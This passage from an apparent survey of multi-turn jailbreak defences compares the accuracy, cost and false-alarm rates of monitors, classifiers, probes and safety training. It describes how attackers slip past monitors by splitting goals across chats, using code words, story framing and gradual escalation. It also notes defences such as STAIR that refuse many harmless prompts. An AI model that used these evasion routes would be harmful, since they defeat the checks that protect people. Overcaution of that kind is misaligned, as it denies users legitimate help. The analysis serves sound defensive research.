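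Some monitors look very accurate in tests. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that its detector caught 92.1% of the attacks in a set of 14,038 samples, and that 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were attacks.

The second figure depends on how common attacks are in the test set. If they made up half of it, the detector would have flagged about 3.9% of the harmless conversations. In a service where one conversation in a thousand was an attack, the same detector would flag about 43 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. A company could send flagged conversations to a more careful check, but it couldn't reasonably refuse them all.

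Defences that check the conversation history don't necessarily work better than those that check single messages. *D-Judge* compares several defences against the same five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, using 159 requests from HarmBench.

| Defence | What it checks | Average success of five attacks | Success of Weng's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Single messages and replies | 40.4% | 15.1% |
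| WildGuard | Single messages and replies | 46.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Single messages and replies | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| Neural Barrier Function | The conversation | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | The conversation | 54.2% | 19.5% |

The Neural Barrier Function learns a boundary around safe states of a conversation and blocks messages that would cross it. Temporal Context Awareness tracks risk as it accumulates over the conversation. Both did worse than all three single-message filters, so how well a classifier recognises harm can matter more than how much of the conversation it reads. However, the comparison doesn't hold false-alarm rates equal, so a filter that blocks more of all messages, including harmless ones, would look better in this table.

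Weng's attack also had a much lower success rate before any defence was added than the 88% originally reported for GPT-4o. *D-Judge* ran all five attacks under one common procedure, which may have weakened Weng's. A defence that leaves it at 15% in this test might leave the original version with a much higher success rate.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to conversations and tested it in *TRACE*. (Their defence is unrelated to He and colleagues' attack of the same name.) The adapted filter reduced the success rate of Weng's attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 80.8% to 25.8%, a far larger drop than Weng's own tests found. But X-Teaming still succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% without the filter. By contrast, the Neural Barrier Function left the success rate of Weng's attack at 74.2% but reduced that of ICON, which embeds requests in authoritative-looking contexts,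 from 86.7% to 7.5%. A monitor's performance against one attack is therefore a poor guide to its performance against another.

The same paper measured how often the model fully answered harmless prompts on sensitive topics. The rate was 93.0% with no defence, 90.3% with the adapted Llama Guard and 87.5% with the Neural Barrier Function. In these tests, the attacks could react to a refusal in their usual ways, but they weren't redesigned to evade a particular monitor.

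Monitoring also takes more computation as conversations grow. In a twelve-turn conversation, a monitor that checks each turn separately reads twelve turns in total. One that rereads the whole conversation at every turn reads 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 turns, unless it can reuse its earlier work. The detector with the 92.1% catch rate saves computation by summarising each turn and then comparing the summaries.

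Even a monitor that judges each conversation perfectly can miss an attack spread over several. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes attackers who split a goal across independent sessions and combine the answers themselves. These attacks aren't multi-turn under the definition used here. The bookshop user could ask about the suspects in one chat and the arrest in another, and only a monitor that linked the two chats could detect this.

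### Judging a reply in its context

A defence can also focus on the reply. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies by themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways testers got past it. Some scattered pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in code words or riddles.

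A bookshop user could do something similar by asking the assistant to refer to each character as a kind of pastry. A classifier that reads only the reply couldn't tell which character "The éclair did it" refers to, because that information is in the user's message.

Anthropic's newer "exchange classifier" checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It does this in batches as the model generates text, so it can stop a reply partway through. To test it, Cunningham and colleagues had people search for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a dangerous field. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

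| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost compared with the earlier system | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage version runs one classifier on everything and a second, which uses more compute, on whatever the first flags. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, which reads numbers the target model has already computed. Most of the compute saving comes from the probe passing only about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier.

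Unlike most defence tests, this one let attackers adapt freely. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. Expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The ranking of the four systems is less certain than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 queries would uncover 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

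The final version refused one query in 2,000 in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. That rate is very low, and some of those queries may have deserved a refusal. But most users never ask about anything close to these weapons, so the average doesn't show the refusal rate for those who do. In a separate analysis, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

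The paper's main results don't separate multi-turn attacks from single messages, so they don't show how much the system would reduce the success of a foot-in-the-door attack. They do show that a system that reads replies in context can withstand persistent people with little overhead, at least on a narrow set of topics. Extending the system to everything in HarmBench would be harder, because harmless and harmful requests about topics such as persuasion or copyright are much more alike.

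### Training the model on conversations

If safety training fails because its examples are single, explicit requests, adding multi-turn conversations should help. *X-Teaming* (2025), which introduced the attack of the same name, also provides a training set of such conversations called XGuard-Train. The X-Teaming attack succeeded 22.6% of the time against a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on 14,000 of these conversations, compared with 80.5% against a version trained without multi-turn safety data.

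The training data affects which attacks a model learns to resist. X-Teaming succeeded 49.1% of the time against a model trained on another dataset, SafeMTData. The other multi-turn attack in the test succeeded about 9% of the time against that model, compared with 19% against the XGuard model. The paper suggests that SafeMTData fits that second attack too closely.

In tests by Miah and colleagues, X-Teaming succeeded 58.3% of the time against X-Guard, the model trained on XGuard-Train. This was more than twice the rate in the original paper. Miah and colleagues' own defence trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation before each reply, rather than only adding examples of refusals.

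In the assessment, the model first lists the manipulation tactics it has noticed, from a set of eleven that includes authority claims, rapport-building and gradual escalation. It then makes the best case that the user's purpose is legitimate and the best case that it is harmful, and scores each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

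In the bookshop, the harmless case might be that the user is choosing a novel for a reading group, and the harmful case would be that each question has brought her closer to the culprit's name. Considering both should keep the assistant from refusing as soon as the questions get more specific, as people's questions often do.

The training data had 4,000 attack conversations from five attack methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations, and 600 that moved gradually towards a sensitive but harmless question. The last group matters because a model trained only on gradual attacks might learn to refuse any conversation that builds gradually.

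The table compares this defence with other trained defences on Llama-3.1-8B. STAIR trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, but doesn't use this kind of two-sided assessment.

| Defence | Average success of seven attacks | Success of Weng's attack | Harmless prompts answered fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 80.8% | 93.0% |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 47.5% | 78.8% |
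| STAIR | 31.4% | 24.2% | 53.1% |
| Miah and colleagues | 14.5% | 20.0% | 93.3% |

The defence carried over to Weng's attack, which wasn't among the five in the training data. The same training also worked on another model, Qwen3-8B, reducing the average attack success rate from 77.0% to 13.8%. STAIR is second-best at resisting attacks, but partly because it refuses or only partly answers nearly half of the harmless prompts.

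The harmless prompts were single messages, though, so the 93.3% doesn't measure how often the model would wrongly refuse at the end of a long, sensitive conversation. Reassuringly, the model rarely flagged any tactic in ordinary multi-turn conversations, but a conversation in which a nurse asks increasingly specific questions about overdoses would be a harder test.

The assessment uses an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. This can slow down every reply, even when nobody is attacking. STAIR used more, at 594 and 660.

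These results are consistent with the earlier prediction that a recognised tactic loses force. In attack conversations, the model flagged at least one tactic in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. Over the same turns, refusals became the most common response, reaching 76%. But the requests also tend to become more explicit, which could cause both changes. To test the prediction, an experimenter could retrain the model in the same way without the list of tactics in the assessment.

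The seven attacks adapted to the model's replies, but they weren't designed around the assessment. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the assessment's format could try to manipulate it or use a tactic missing from the list. Even without this knowledge, an attacker can succeed more often by making more attempts. Against the trained Llama model, the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 11.7% of requests in three attempts and 38.3% in ten.

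### Reading the model's internal signals

Probes like the one in Anthropic's final system can also work as detectors without a second language model to read the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

They also tested Gemini models as detectors by asking them to classify the same conversations. The harmless conversations in the table were about cybersecurity. They resembled attacks but never became malicious.

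| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaging over the text | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Simple probe, using the highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |

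The two simple probes show how easily a detector can reduce missed attacks at the expense of more false alarms, or the reverse. One averaged over the whole text, which dilutes a harmful passage in a long conversation, so it missed most of the multi-turn attacks. The other relied on the most suspicious stretch of text and caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations. It would look like the best detector in the table if a paper reported only missed attacks.

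The selected probe missed multi-turn attacks about three times as often as short ones, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. This would make sense if harm that builds up gradually looks different inside a model from harm in a blunt request, as the experiments on Crescendo suggested. But the attacks were synthetic, and other differences between the two sets could also explain the higher miss rate. The percentages for harmless conversations suggest that there were only 61 of them, so the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by five conversations.

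Probes are valuable mainly because they are cheap to run. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model detector. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the rest, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors overall than using either detector alone, though the estimates were too uncertain to confirm the difference.

In the study's "adaptive red teaming" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request in a story, and the selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests. Despite the name, the final version rewrote each request only once and didn't use feedback from the probe, so a real attacker could probably do better. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

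Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The published figures are error rates for detectors run on prompts, but they don't show how often multi-turn attacks succeed against Gemini with the probes in place.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

Many automated attacks rely on a judge to measure their progress. *D-Judge* disrupts this by rewriting the target's replies so that they keep their meaning but sound more harmful than they are. In the bookshop, the assistant's remark that the last chapter is sad might be reworded to sound like a major spoiler. An automated attacker might then build on the wrong answer, or stop because the judge has mistakenly reported success.

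The defence reduced the average success rate of the five attacks on GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%, and the success rate of Weng's attack from 24.1% to 5.0%. This was by far the largest reduction in that comparison. The defence also remained fairly effective when the attacker adapted. X-Teaming's success rate was 73.0% with no defence and 17.0% when its judge was warned that replies might have been rewritten. The rate rose to 30.8% when X-Teaming continued after its judge classified an attempt as successful.

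However, the defence protects against automated searches more than against people. A person who reads the replies can see that she hasn't learned the culprit's name. The paper also says the defence is unlikely to work against prompts that attackers prepare on another model, which include some of the fixed scripts and borrowed histories described earlier.

The rewriting also takes time, since an ordinary reply needs 1.5 attempts on average before one passes a check that its meaning hasn't changed. Scores on a general test of conversation fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. Some of that drop may come from the scoring method, because a language model did the scoring and the rewrites are designed to influence such judges. Performance barely changed on a test of following exact instructions, which needed no judge.

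### How newer models fare

Most of the defence results come from GPT-4o or models with about 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested larger and newer models. For each model, the table shows BLUEPRINT's success rate without added defences, alongside the rates for Crescendo and the best rival attack.

| Target model | BLUEPRINT | Best rival attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | FlipAttack, 90.0% | 16.3% |
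| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100.0% | CL-GSO, 95.0% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | CL-GSO, 91.2% | 22.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 75.0% | Mousetrap, 47.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | X-Teaming, 23.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | CodeAttack, 52.5% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.1 resisted most of the attacks well. Of the eleven attacks compared with BLUEPRINT, three never succeeded and none had a success rate above 24%. BLUEPRINT still succeeded on 47 of the 80 requests (59%), though it could try up to 24 conversations for each. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 48% to 69%.

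Against the three most vulnerable models, a single-turn attack succeeded almost as often as the multi-turn attack, so fixing their multi-turn weaknesses alone wouldn't make them safe. Results also depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with almost none of the fixed five-message scripts used by Kumarappan and Mujoo, but BLUEPRINT succeeded against it on every request.

The reported success rates may be too high in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues had six models rescore the final replies, and these judges rated between 48.7% and 71.1% of them as full successes. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores gave a 79.2% success rate during the search but only 54.1% on rescoring. The researchers caution that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the original scores also guided the search. All six judges still rated GLM-4.7, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B as the more resistant half of the models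 tested.

Models with public weights weren't always easier to jailbreak. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, resisted BLUEPRINT better than GPT-5.1 did. But a company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor every conversation. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the monitoring, which leaves only the defences trained into the model, and further training may weaken those.

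None of the models in these results is newer than 2025, so they don't show how the leading models of late 2026 respond. Anthropic's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also isn't comparable to BLUEPRINT's success rates, because Anthropic's testers asked only about weapons and the score counted methods that worked across many questions.

Developers can run a version of Weng's foot-in-the-door attack with garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The test is inactive by default, and its standard setting uses three levels of escalation. Weng's attack worked best with nine to twelve levels, so a model that passes the standard test may still fail against a more gradual attack.
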